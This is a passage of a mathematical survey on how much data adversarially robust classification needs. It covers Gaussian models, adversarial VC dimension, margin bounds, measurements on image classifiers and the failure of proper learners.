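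One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Take $w = y_1x_1$ as a list of weights and predict the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle = \sum_j w_jx_j$. On a fresh example the prediction is right if the score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive. Multiplying out (and absorbing the labels into the noise, which is symmetric) gives

$$y\langle w,x\rangle = p + \sigma\langle\theta, g_1+g\rangle + \sigma^2\langle g_1,g\rangle.$$

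The second term has typical size $\sigma\sqrt{2p}$, which is of order $p^{3/4}$. The third has typical size $\sigma^2\sqrt{p} = c^2p$. If $c$ is small enough, the first term dominates both, and the error is below 1% with high probability.

These weights do badly against the adversary, who can lower the score by $\rho\sum_j|w_j|$ by moving each coordinate by $\rho$ against the sign of its weight. With one example, the weights are nearly all noise and average about $0.8\sigma$ in absolute value, so the score drops by about $0.8\rho\sigma p$. This drop exceeds the signal $p$ when $\rho$ is above $1.25/\sigma$, a threshold of order $p^{-1/4}$ that shrinks as the dimension grows.

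More examples help because averaging $y_ix_i$ over $m$ of them reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. The damage falls to about $0.8\rho\sigma p/\sqrt{m}$, and the signal exceeds it once $m$ is above roughly $0.64\,\rho^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt{p}$, this threshold is of order $\rho^2\sqrt{p}$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that $64\rho^2\sqrt{p}$ examples bring the robust error down to 1% if $\sigma \le p^{1/4}/32$ and $\rho$ lies between $p^{-1/4}/4$ and $1/4$.

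Their lower bound has to cover every possible learner. Suppose that $\theta$ is itself random, with independent standard normal coordinates. After $m$ examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{m}{m+\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m y_ix_i.$$

Given only the training data, new inputs of class $+1$ follow a Gaussian distribution centered at $\hat\theta$, and those of class $-1$ follow an equally wide Gaussian centered at $-\hat\theta$. If no coordinate of $\hat\theta$ is larger than $\rho$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract $\hat\theta$ from every input of class $+1$ and add it to every input of class $-1$, whatever the classifier is. Both distributions are then identical and centered at the origin, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average.

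The coordinates of $\hat\theta$ are normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{m/(m+\sigma^2)}$, and the largest of $p$ such numbers is about $\sqrt{2\ln p}$ standard deviations. The attack therefore works when $m$ is below about $\rho^2\sigma^2/(2\ln p)$. The published bound has 8 in place of 2 and gives an expected robust error of at least $\frac12(1-1/p)$. In this model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy for constant $\rho$ needs between order $\sqrt{p}/\log p$ and order $\sqrt{p}$ examples.

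### Closing the log p gap

The logarithm in the lower bound comes from requiring the adversary to erase every coordinate of $\hat\theta$, including the largest. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) dropped that requirement in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* and calculated the exact minimum robust error for the same random $\theta$.

The adversary's best strategy is to bring the two clouds as close together as possible. A coordinate of $\hat\theta$ smaller than $\rho$ goes to zero, and every other coordinate shrinks by $\rho$. The best classifier turns out to be linear, and its weights are whatever is left:

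$$w_j = \operatorname{sign}(\hat\theta_j)\,\max\big(|\hat\theta_j| - \rho,\; 0\big).$$

Its robust error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\|w\|/\sigma'$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of $w$ and $\sigma'$, the width of the clouds, is very close to $\sigma$. To show that no classifier does better, Bhagoji and colleagues use optimal transport, the theory of pairing the points of two distributions to minimize a quantity summed over the pairs. If the adversary can turn an input of class $+1$ and an input of class $-1$ into the same point, any classifier must get one of them wrong, so a pairing with many such pairs means that every classifier has a large robust error.

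They remark that their exact formula removes the gap between the 2018 bounds, but not which of the two orders survives. The formula does settle it. A coordinate gets a nonzero weight only if $|\hat\theta_j|$ exceeds $\rho$. For $m$ well below $\sigma^2$, that means exceeding its standard deviation by a factor of about $t = \rho\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, which happens with probability of roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. The classifier works once $\|w\|^2$ is comparable to $\sigma^2$, which is of order $\sqrt{p}$, so about $\sqrt{p}$ surviving coordinates are enough, up to smaller logarithmic corrections. Setting $p\,e^{-t^2/2} = \sqrt{p}$ gives $t^2 = \ln p$, and so

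$$m \approx \frac{\rho^2\sigma^2}{\ln p}.$$

For constant $\rho$ and large $p$, the best possible robust error drops from about one half to about zero around this value. The true order of the sample complexity is therefore $\sqrt{p}/\log p$, which matches the lower bound. The upper bound has an extra logarithmic factor because it relies on plain averaging, which keeps many small weights that help the adversary more than the classifier.

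At realistic sizes, the optimal rule reduces the number of examples needed, relative to averaging, by less than $\log p$ suggests. With $p = 10^6$ dimensions, $\rho = 0.5$ and noise level $\sigma = 20.7$, a single example gives an ordinary error of 1%. A robust error of 1% requires about 107 examples with averaging and about 41 with the optimal rule. The ratio is 2.6, whereas $\ln p$ is 13.8.

This settles the gap for a random $\theta$. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, took the worst case over $\theta$ instead, but they bounded a different quantity. Let $r$ be the distance between the two centres after the adversary has moved them together, in units of the noise. They prove upper and lower bounds on the excess robust risk that agree up to lower-order terms in $r$, both of order

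$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac{p}{m}.$$

An ordinary problem whose clouds are $r$ apart has the same rate. Their learner estimates and inverts a $p \times p$ covariance matrix, which takes at least $p$ examples, so their theorem tells us little about what happens when the number of examples is near $\sqrt{p}$.

It does expose a defect in averaging. As $m$ grows, the average converges to $\theta$, which gives the best ordinary classifier but generally not the best robust one. When the two differ, the excess robust risk of averaging stays above zero even with unlimited data.

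Dan and colleagues also show that the best robust error depends heavily on how $\theta$ is spread across coordinates. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and the adversary can move each coordinate by $6/\sqrt{p}$. If $\theta$ has length 6 and is spread evenly over all coordinates, the adversary can erase it, and no classifier does better than random guessing. If $\theta$ has the same length but lies along a single coordinate, the adversary can barely shrink it in high dimension, and the best robust error is practically zero. The two problems are equally easy without an adversary.

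### How far the Gaussian result reaches

Unlike the general problem, the Gaussian theorem fixes the type of distribution. Its linear classifiers, halfspaces through the origin, have VC dimension $p$, so in the worst case even ordinary learning needs on the order of $p/\varepsilon$ examples. In the Gaussian case, ordinary learning needs only one example and robust learning needs on the order of $\sqrt{p}$, both far below that bound. So the result does not conflict with the 2026 claim that robustness needs no extra data in the worst case.

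Even a small change of distribution can remove the need for extra data. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, each input coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. The class centre is an unknown list of signs, and each coordinate of an input agrees with its class with probability $\frac12 + \tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $p^{-1/4}$. One example again suffices for ordinary accuracy. For $\rho$ below $3\tau$, linear classifiers need at least on the order of $\rho^2p/\log p$ examples to be robust, which is again about $\sqrt{p}/\log p$ at the top of that range.

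A slightly nonlinear classifier needs no extra data in this second problem. It first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and then applies the weights learned from a single example. The need for more data therefore comes from the adversary combined with the restriction to linear classifiers. In the Gaussian model, no choice of classifier helps, because the lower bound covers all classifiers.

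The extra examples need not be labelled either. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), Zhai and colleagues prove that one labelled example is enough in the Gaussian model if the learner also has sufficiently many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled inputs form two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, from which the learner can estimate the line through $\theta$ and $-\theta$. It then uses the one label to determine which cluster belongs to which class. Since labels are usually more expensive than inputs, the $\sqrt{p}$ is much less of a concern in practice, at least for data that cluster this neatly.

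### Measurements on image classifiers

Schmidt and colleagues also looked for the gap in three standard collections of real images: MNIST (handwritten digits in near black and white), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (photographed house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images). They trained convolutional networks adversarially. At each step, an attack called projected gradient descent repeatedly nudges the pixels to increase the network's loss, without leaving the allowed set, and the network then trains on the result.

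In these 2018 experiments with the full training sets, the MNIST network reached about 90% robust accuracy on test images, close to its accuracy in training. The CIFAR-10 network classified its whole training set correctly under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was 47%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of about 87%. The CIFAR-10 network therefore had enough capacity to be robust on images it had seen, but this robustness generalized poorly to new ones.

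To measure the effect of data, they trained on random, class-balanced subsets of increasing size, each containing the previous one. For every subset size and attack strength, they recorded the best accuracy across all their training settings. Reaching a given accuracy took significantly more images under attack than without one. On SVHN, the only one of the three datasets large enough for the curves to flatten, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. The rounding trick from the second model also helped on MNIST, where a fixed thresholding layer at the front of the network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to black or white.

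Another possible explanation for low robust accuracy is that no robust classifier exists, because images of different classes lie too close together. Bhagoji and colleagues tested this on 2,000 training images from each of two classes by pairing images from different classes that the adversary could make identical. When the adversary could change every pixel by a limited amount, as in Schmidt's experiments, they found almost no such pairs on MNIST or its clothing counterpart, Fashion-MNIST, until the limit reached half the brightness range. When the limit was on the total (Euclidean) change, adversarially trained networks had higher error than the minimum implied by the pairing, most clearly on CIFAR-10. A better classifier may therefore exist, although a sample larger than these 4,000 images could contain closer pairs.

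Part of the gap came from the training procedure. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter tracked robust loss throughout adversarial training. After a certain point, further training lowered the loss on the training images but raised it on test images. Ordinary deep networks rarely behave like this, even when they fit their training data perfectly. Stopping early cut the robust test error of a CIFAR-10 network from 31.1% to 28.4% against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of at most 128/255, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. With early stopping, the original form of adversarial training matched the best methods of 2020. A robust generalisation gap therefore may not come only from a shortage of data, since the same training images can give different results depending on when training stops.

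These figures are now out of date, and newer experiments use much larger training sets. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used synthetic CIFAR-10 images from diffusion models and similar generators, with runs of 5, 10 and 30 million images for some of the generators, compared with 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself. Each network saw each image only once, so the fitted curves show how much each additional distinct image helps. The evaluation used AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that is harder to withstand than projected gradient descent alone. The curves predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. If that is right, no amount of similar data would raise robust accuracy to the level of ordinary accuracy.

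The later *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares large pretrained networks and fits their average attack success rate, in percent, as $141.18 - 13.39\log_{10}(\text{number of parameters})$. In this fit, networks with ten times as many parameters have a rate about 13 percentage points lower on average. This is limited evidence about worst-case robustness because the attacks, such as random noise, geometric masks and changes of style, do not search for the most damaging perturbation. Larger networks also tend to get more training data, so a fit on size alone cannot separate the effect of size from that of data. None of these experiments tests a worst-case bound, because they use photographs and such a bound concerns the hardest distribution for a hypothesis class.

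### Requiring agreement with the true function

So far, the right answer for an altered input has been the label of the original. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, studied a different error. They assume a true function $c$ in the class $H$ that labels every possible input, and they require the classifier to agree with $c$ at the altered input itself:

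$$\Pr_x\big[\,\text{there is a } z \in U(x) \text{ with } h(z) \neq c(z)\,\big].$$

Either error can be zero when the other is not. In the earlier example, the numbers 1 and 3 have labels 0 and 1, and we can take the true function to be the threshold at 2. When the adversary could shift numbers by 1.5, no classifier had a robust risk below one half. Under the new error, the true function always has zero error, because the right answer changes along with the input. With shifts of 0.5, any threshold above 1.5 and up to 2.5 had zero robust risk, and a learner could find one from two examples. But if the true threshold is 1.2, a learner that chose 2 makes a mistake under the new error when the adversary moves 1 to 1.3, because the right answer there is 1 and the learner outputs 0. The learner cannot discover this, because the training data never include anything between 1 and 3.

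The same difficulty arises for almost every class. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that when the inputs are strings of $p$ bits and the adversary can flip at most one bit, no non-trivial class is learnable for all distributions in this sense. Here, a class is trivial if it has at most two members and they disagree on every input.

A non-trivial class has two members $c_1$ and $c_2$ that agree on some input and disagree on another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, at some step a string $x$ on which they agree is followed by a string $x'$ on which they disagree. Suppose the data consist of $x$ alone. Every training example is then identical whether the truth is $c_1$ or $c_2$, and the adversary always presents $x'$, so the learner is always wrong for at least one of the two, however much data it has. This does not contradict the distribution-free guarantees for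 the label-based robust risk, because distributions are arbitrary in both settings but the definition of error is different.

To get positive results, Gourdeau and colleagues also restricted the distribution. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if all the bits in some chosen set are 1, and 0 otherwise. When the strings are uniformly random, monotone conjunctions are learnable from a number of examples polynomial in $p$ if the adversary can flip at most $O(\log p)$ bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than $\log p$.

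A simple learner handles the first case by starting with the conjunction of all $p$ bits and deleting every bit that is 0 in some example labelled 1. It never deletes a bit that belongs to the true conjunction, so it can be wrong only where the true conjunction equals 1. Let the adversary flip up to $b$ bits, and let $\ell$ be the number of bits in the true conjunction.

If $\ell$ is at least $4b$ and at least $8\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ a random string has more than $b$ zeros among those $\ell$ bits. The adversary then cannot reach any string where the true function is 1, so the learner is safe even if it has learned nothing. If $\ell$ is smaller, a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the examples have label 1, and about $\log_2(p/\delta)$ of those are enough to delete every irrelevant bit and recover the true function exactly. When $4b$ is the larger of the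 two limits, the learner therefore needs at most on the order of $2^{4b}\log_2(p/\delta)$ examples. For $b = C\log_2p$, the first factor is $p^{4C}$, which is polynomial in $p$ but can still be large. With $p = 1{,}000$ and $b = 10$, it is about a trillion.

For larger $b$, take two conjunctions of $2b$ bits each with no bit in common. (This requires $b \le p/4$, but learning is only harder against a stronger adversary.) Each conjunction outputs 1 on a fraction $2^{-2b}$ of all strings. If $b$ grows faster than $\log p$, this fraction is smaller than one over any polynomial, so whichever conjunction is the true one, a polynomial-sized sample almost certainly contains only zeros as labels, and the learner cannot tell the two apart. At least half of all strings have at most $b$ zeros among the bits of the first conjunction. From nearly all of these, the adversary can reach a string where the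 first conjunction outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Any classifier's label for that string disagrees with one of the two conjunctions, so for at least one of them, its error against the adversary is close to one quarter or more.

The $\log p$ in this theorem limits the adversary's budget, unlike the $\log p$ in the Gaussian model, which multiplies a number of examples. The limit arises because the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of flips $b$, so it stays polynomial in $p$ only while $b$ is of order $\log p$.

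## The first general bounds, by uniform convergence (2018–2022)

Bounds that hold for every distribution first came from uniform convergence. If the share of robust errors in training, $\hat R_U$, is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the robust risk throughout $H$, then RERM's choice $\hat h$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier $h^*$:

$$R_U(\hat h) \;\le\; \hat R_U(\hat h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;\le\; \hat R_U(h^*) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;\le\; R_U(h^*) + \varepsilon.$$

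The middle step holds because RERM minimises the training error.

The robust loss class consists of functions on labelled examples with values 0 and 1, so the classical sample sizes apply to it, with its VC dimension $v$ in place of $d$. RERM needs at most on the order of $(v\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples in the realizable setting and $(v + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic one. Applying these bounds to a given $H$ and $U$ requires a bound on $v$.

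### The adversarial VC dimension

In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) named $v$ the adversarial VC dimension. They replace each classifier $h$ with a corrupted version that has three possible outputs. At $x$ it outputs 1 if $h$ equals 1 on all of $U(x)$, 0 if $h$ equals 0 on all of $U(x)$, and otherwise a symbol that counts as wrong under either label. The ordinary error of the corrupted classifier equals the robust risk of $h$. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest $n$ for which the corrupted classifiers produce all $2^n$ patterns of right and wrong on some set of $n$ labelled examples.

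The labels matter in this definition. Without an adversary, changing an example's label only swaps right and wrong for every classifier, so if the classifiers produce every pattern of right and wrong on a set under one labelling, they do so under every labelling. This argument fails with an adversary because the special symbol is wrong under either label.

Their sample bound, $C\,(v\log(v/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ for a universal constant $C$, contains an avoidable logarithm. They note themselves that chaining would improve it.

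Schmidt and colleagues had left open how much data it takes to learn halfspaces robustly when the distribution is arbitrary. Cullina and colleagues answered this for an adversary who may add to $x$ any vector from a closed convex set $B$ that is symmetric about the origin, such as the box of changes of at most $\rho$ to each pixel. For every bounded $B$, the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces in $p$ dimensions is $p+1$, the same as their ordinary VC dimension.

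The proof is short. Write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, and let a halfspace predict the sign of $\langle a,x\rangle - b$. By adding a vector from $B$, the adversary can push this score the wrong way by at most

$$\|a\|_* = \max_{v\in B}\,\langle a,v\rangle,$$

which for the box is $\rho\sum_j|a_j|$. Multiplying $a$ and $b$ by the same positive number leaves the classifier unchanged, so we can take $\|a\|_*=1$. The halfspace is then robustly right on example $i$ exactly when $s_i = y_i(\langle a,x_i\rangle - b)$ exceeds 1. Without an adversary it would only have to exceed 0.

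For $n$ fixed examples, the list $(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ depends linearly on the $p+1$ numbers in $a$ and $b$, so all such lists lie in a subspace of dimension at most $p+1$. If $n \ge p+2$, some nonzero vector $w$ is orthogonal to that subspace, and we can choose its sign so that $\sum_i w_i \ge 0$. If a halfspace were right on exactly the examples with $w_i > 0$, then $s_i - 1$ would be positive where $w_i$ is positive and at most zero elsewhere, so $\sum_i w_i(s_i-1)$ would be positive. But this sum equals $-\sum_i w_i \le 0$, because $\sum_i w_is_i = 0$. No halfspace produces this pattern, so halfspaces cannot shatter $p+2$ examples. They do shatter $p+1$ examples if these are spread so far apart that the adversary's moves make no difference.

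The adversarial VC dimension can also fall. If the adversary may change $q$ coordinates without limit, a halfspace that gives weight to any of them is wrong on every example, and the dimension drops to $p+1-q$. If the adversary can present any input at all, the dimension is at most 1, however large $d$ is.

More surprisingly, the adversarial VC dimension can exceed $d$. Cullina and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are lists of $p$ integers and each classifier outputs 1 at a single list $c$ and 0 everywhere else. No classifier outputs 1 on two inputs, so $d=1$. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to 1. Let $x_i$ be the list with $-1$ in position $i$ and $1$ in all others, and give each $x_i$ the label 0. If $c$ contains only zeros and ones, the adversary can move $x_i$ to $c$ exactly when $c_i=0$, because a coordinate that starts at $-1$ can reach 0 but not 1. The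 classifier for $c$ therefore makes a robust error on exactly those $x_i$ with $c_i=0$. Varying $c$ produces all $2^p$ error patterns, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least $p$.

Yet learning here requires no data. Every classifier in the class is wrong on every example with label 1, since $U(x)$ always contains points other than $c$. The constant classifier 0 makes the same errors on those examples and none on the rest, so it is at least as good as any member of the class. It is not in the class, so only an improper learner can output it. The adversarial VC dimension gives an upper bound on the number of examples RERM needs, but this bound can greatly exceed the number needed by other learners.

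### At most k perturbations of each input

When each $U(x)$ has at most $k$ members, Sauer's lemma bounds $v$ without any geometry. Take $m$ examples and list all their perturbations, which gives at most $mk$ points. The labels that $h$ gives to those points determine on which examples it makes a robust error, so there are no more error patterns than labellings of the $mk$ points, and $H$ produces at most $(emk/d)^d$ of these. If the robust loss class shatters the $m$ examples, then

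$$2^m \le \left(\frac{emk}{d}\right)^d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m \le d\log_2\frac{emk}{d}.$$

Both sides of the inequality increase with $m$, but the left side grows much faster. For $k \ge 2$ the inequality implies $m \le 2d\log_2(ek)$, so $v$ is at most of order $d\log k$.

With $d=10$ and $k=1{,}000$, the inequality holds only up to $m=153$. Using the exact sum in Sauer's lemma lowers this limit only to 150. Squaring the number of perturbations, to a million, raises the limit from 153 to 260.

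Attias (2024), in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, states this bound on $v$ as a lemma and derives from it that RERM succeeds with

$$O\!\left(\frac{d\log k\,\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad O\!\left(\frac{d\log k + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

examples in the realizable and agnostic settings. The realizable bound multiplies two logarithms. One comes from counting perturbed copies, the other from the classical analysis of consistent learners, and in the agnostic setting chaining removes the second but not the first. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and with the same $d$ and $k$, leaving out constants and $\delta$, the formulas give about 32,000 and 690,000 examples, compared with 1,000 and 100,000 without an adversary.

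A bound of order $d\log k$ on $v$ is the best possible in general. In the integer example, each input has $k=3^p$ perturbations. For $p=100$, the construction shatters 100 examples, and the counting argument allows at most 167. Some proper learning problems also need the $\log k$ factor in their sample complexity, but the voting learners of 2026 avoid it.

For classes with geometric structure, the counting bound can be very loose. For halfspaces on the 784-pixel images described earlier, with $k=17^{784}$, counting allows about 2.5 million shattered examples, but the adversarial VC dimension is at most 785. The bound is loose because it counts labelings of an image's perturbed copies as if a halfspace could label them almost independently, and because it counts every distinct labeling when all that matters is whether any copy gets the wrong label.

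### Mixtures of classifiers

Work on a finite number of perturbations began before adversarial training became common. In 2015, as Attias recounts, Feige, Mansour and Schapire modelled robust learning as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a probability distribution over classifiers in $H$, and the adversary chooses among $k$ perturbations of each input without knowing which classifier will be drawn.

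Randomness helps the learner here. Suppose $U(x)$ contains two points, and one classifier is wrong only on the first and another only on the second. Each classifier alone makes a robust error at $x$, but a classifier chosen between them by a fair coin flip is wrong only half the time, whichever point the adversary picks.

The algorithm of Feige and colleagues keeps a weight on every perturbation of every training example. In each round it calls ordinary ERM to find the classifier with the smallest weighted error, then raises the weights of the perturbations that this classifier mislabels. With $m$ training examples and up to $k$ perturbations of each, a uniform mixture of the classifiers found in $4m\log k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible mixture on the training set. For $m=1{,}000$, $k=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the algorithm makes about 2.8 million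 ERM calls, each on up to a million weighted points. Feige and colleagues needed on the order of $\log(|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$ examples for the mixture to do equally well on fresh data, a bound that is finite only when the class $H$ is finite.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, extended the guarantee to infinite classes and improved the dependence on $\varepsilon$. In their first version, of 2018, the bound grew roughly like $dk\log k/\varepsilon^2$. The published version gives

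$$O\!\left(\frac{kd\,\log^{3/2+\alpha}(kd) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

for any $\alpha>0$, which is still nearly linear in $k$. It is tempting to read $d\log k$ as a later improvement of this bound, but the two are about different losses. The $d\log k$ bound counts an example as an error if the chosen classifier mislabels any perturbation. The bound for mixtures uses the largest share of the mixture that is wrong on any one perturbation, which can be any number between 0 and 1.

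The proof for mixtures works with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely a class of functions can match random signs. Flip a fair coin for each training example to get signs $\sigma_i = \pm1$, find the function $f$ in the class that makes $\frac1m\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i)$ largest, and average that largest value over the coin flips. Call the result $\mathcal R$. For functions with values between 0 and 1, the training average is then within

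$$2\mathcal R + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true mean for the whole class at once (counting the deviation in one direction), with probability $1-\delta$. A class of VC dimension $d$ has $\mathcal R$ at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. Passing to mixtures costs nothing, because a weighted average never matches the signs better than its best member does. The adversary, however, takes the largest of $k$ such averages, one for each perturbation, and the inequality that handles this maximum multiplies the complexity by $\sqrt k$ and some logarithms. Setting $\sqrt{kd/m}$ equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $m = kd/\varepsilon^2$.

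For $d=10$, $k=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula with its logarithms gives about 2.8 billion examples, compared with 690,000 for RERM. The guarantee is broader, since it compares the learner with the best mixture, not only the best single classifier. It also implies a bound for majority votes. If a vote is wrong on some perturbation, at least half of the mixture is wrong there, so the vote's robust risk is at most twice the mixture's loss.

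The linear growth in $k$ may come from the method. Attias notes that sample compression can give a bound of about $d\log k/\varepsilon^4$ for mixtures, which improves the dependence on $k$ but worsens the dependence on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring other logarithmic factors, the compression bound is smaller only when $k$ exceeds about 117,000. His thesis leaves open whether $d\log k/\varepsilon^2$ is achievable for this loss.

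### Margins and the dimension of the input

RERM is rarely practical, because the number of robust errors is hard to minimise directly. Cullina and colleagues point out that practitioners instead fit a real-valued score with a smooth loss. A linear score $\langle w,x\rangle$ has margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ on an example with label $y=\pm1$. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and larger the further the score then is from zero. When the weights have Euclidean length at most $W$ and the inputs at most $A$, the Rademacher complexity of the margins is at most $WA/\sqrt m$. The error is then at most the share of training examples with margin below some $\gamma$, plus $2WA/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ and a term that depends on $\delta$. The dimension $p$ does not appear explicitly, which makes margin bounds attractive for inputs with many coordinates.

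Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied what happens to this complexity when the adversary can move each coordinate by up to $\rho$. As in the Gaussian model, the adversary can lower every margin by $\rho\sum_j|w_j|$. This penalty is the same for every example, so in the Rademacher complexity it gets multiplied by the average of the random signs, which is typically of size $1/\sqrt m$. The sum of the $|w_j|$ can be as large as $W\sqrt p$ when all weights are equal. The complexity is therefore at most

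$$\frac{WA}{\sqrt m} + \frac{\rho W\sqrt p}{2\sqrt m}.$$

Keeping the second term's contribution to the margin bound below $\varepsilon$ requires $\rho^2W^2p/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ examples, which grows linearly with $p$. Yin and colleagues show that this dependence on dimension is unavoidable for the Rademacher complexity when $W$ bounds the Euclidean norm of the weights. If $W$ bounds $\sum_j|w_j|$ instead, the second term is only $\rho W/(2\sqrt m)$.

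This is consistent with the halfspace result, because the VC bound for halfspaces contains $p$ even without an adversary, while the margin bound contains it only with one. The size of the second term relative to the first depends on the data. The longest perturbation has Euclidean length $\rho\sqrt p$. If this is at most $A$, the second term is at most half the first, and the number of examples needed rises by a factor of at most 2.25. The second term can dominate when only a few coordinates are informative. For inputs of length 1 with $p=784$ and $\rho=0.5$, it is $14W/(2\sqrt m)$, or seven times the first. A limit on $\sum_j|w_j|$ suits such data better because it favours classifiers that use few coordinates.

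Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, treated other ways of measuring the perturbation. Write $\|v\|_r = (\sum_j|v_j|^r)^{1/r}$, which is Euclidean length for $r=2$ and the largest coordinate in the limit $r=\infty$. If perturbations satisfy $\|v\|_r\le\rho$ and weights satisfy $\|w\|_q\le W$, the same calculation gives an extra term of at most

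$$\frac{\rho W}{2\sqrt m}\,\max\!\big(1,\;p^{\,1-1/r-1/q}\big).$$

For $r=\infty$ and $q=2$ this is the factor $\sqrt p$ again. When both limits are Euclidean, the exponent is zero and the dimension disappears.

For neural networks, no simple formula gives the worst margin. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*, replaced the network with a transformed function whose ordinary risk is at least the robust risk of the original, and bounded that function's complexity. Their transformation lets the adversary choose a separate perturbation for each path through the network. This can only overstate the damage, so the guarantee is valid but may be loose. Awasthi and colleagues directly bounded the robust loss of networks with one hidden layer.

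### Infinite perturbation sets without geometry

In the linear case, an infinite set of perturbations affects the margin through a single number, $\|a\|_*$ or its equivalent. An arbitrary class and perturbation map may have no such summary. The argument can then only count labellings, which gives no bound when $k$ is infinite.

Uniform convergence can fail at every sample size even when $d=1$, so a sharper count would not fix the method. The integer example extends to infinite sequences, with the adversary still able to change every coordinate by up to 1. The class still has $d=1$, but the earlier construction now works on the first $n$ coordinates for every $n$, so the adversarial VC dimension is infinite. If the data are uniform over the first $2m$ of the constructed inputs, all with label 0, a training set of size $m$ contains at most half of them. Some classifier in the class is robustly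 correct on all of those and wrong on all the others. It has no robust training error but a robust risk of at least one half, even though always predicting 0 has zero robust risk and requires no examples.

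## Why choosing a classifier from the class can fail, and why log k is then necessary (2019)

Uniform convergence fails for the class of infinite integer sequences, but a proper learner can still succeed. Each classifier outputs 1 only at a single sequence $c$, so the learner can pick a $c$ whose first coordinate is a random number from 1 to $N$. The adversary can turn an input into $c$ only if the input's first coordinate is within 1 of that number. This happens with probability at most $3/N$ for any distribution, so the adversary can rarely exploit the chosen classifier when $N$ is large.

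Montasser and colleagues built a class of VC dimension 1 with no harmless members. They proved that no proper learner can learn it robustly, however many examples it is given.

### Private points

The construction works with balls in any metric, but the number line is enough to illustrate it. Suppose the adversary can move a number by up to 1, and the inputs 0, 10 and 20, called the centres, all have label 1. Their perturbation sets are the intervals [−1, 1], [9, 11] and [19, 21], which do not overlap.

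The class has one classifier for each of the eight ways to select some of the three centres. That classifier outputs 1 everywhere except at one point inside the perturbation set of each selected centre. No two classifiers share such a point, so these are private points. One possible choice is:

| Centres on which the classifier fails | Its private points, where it outputs 0 |
|---|---|
| none | none |
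| 20 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 10.2 |
| 10 and 20 | 10.3, 20.3 |
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 and 20 | 0.5, 20.5 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.6, 10.6 |
| all three | 0.7, 10.7, 20.7 |

The class has VC dimension $d = 1$. It can label the point 0.5 either way, so $d \geq 1$. It cannot shatter two points, because there is always a pair of labels that no classifier in the class produces. If one of the points is not private, every classifier outputs 1 there. If both are private to the same classifier, like 0.5 and 20.5, they always get equal labels. If they are private to different classifiers, like 0.5 and 0.6, no classifier outputs 0 at both.

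The robust loss class shatters all three examples. The classifier with private points 0.5 and 20.5, for instance, makes robust errors only on the centres 0 and 20, because the adversary can move 0 to 0.5 and 20 to 20.5 but cannot move 10 to either. Each of the other seven error patterns likewise belongs to one classifier. With $m$ centres and $2^m$ classifiers, the same construction gives a class of VC dimension 1 whose robust loss class has VC dimension $m$.

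The integer class of Cullina and colleagues already had such a gap, but in their example a single point lies in the perturbation sets of many inputs. Here the perturbation sets are disjoint balls, and the designer of the class can choose which classifiers to keep.

### Why every proper learner fails

The class in the table still contains a harmless classifier, the one without private points. Removing it and a few others gives the lower bound. Montasser and colleagues prove that for every $m$ there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner fails for some distribution. The class contains a perfectly robust classifier for that distribution, but the learner's output after $m$ examples has robust risk above $1/8$ with probability at least $1/7$.

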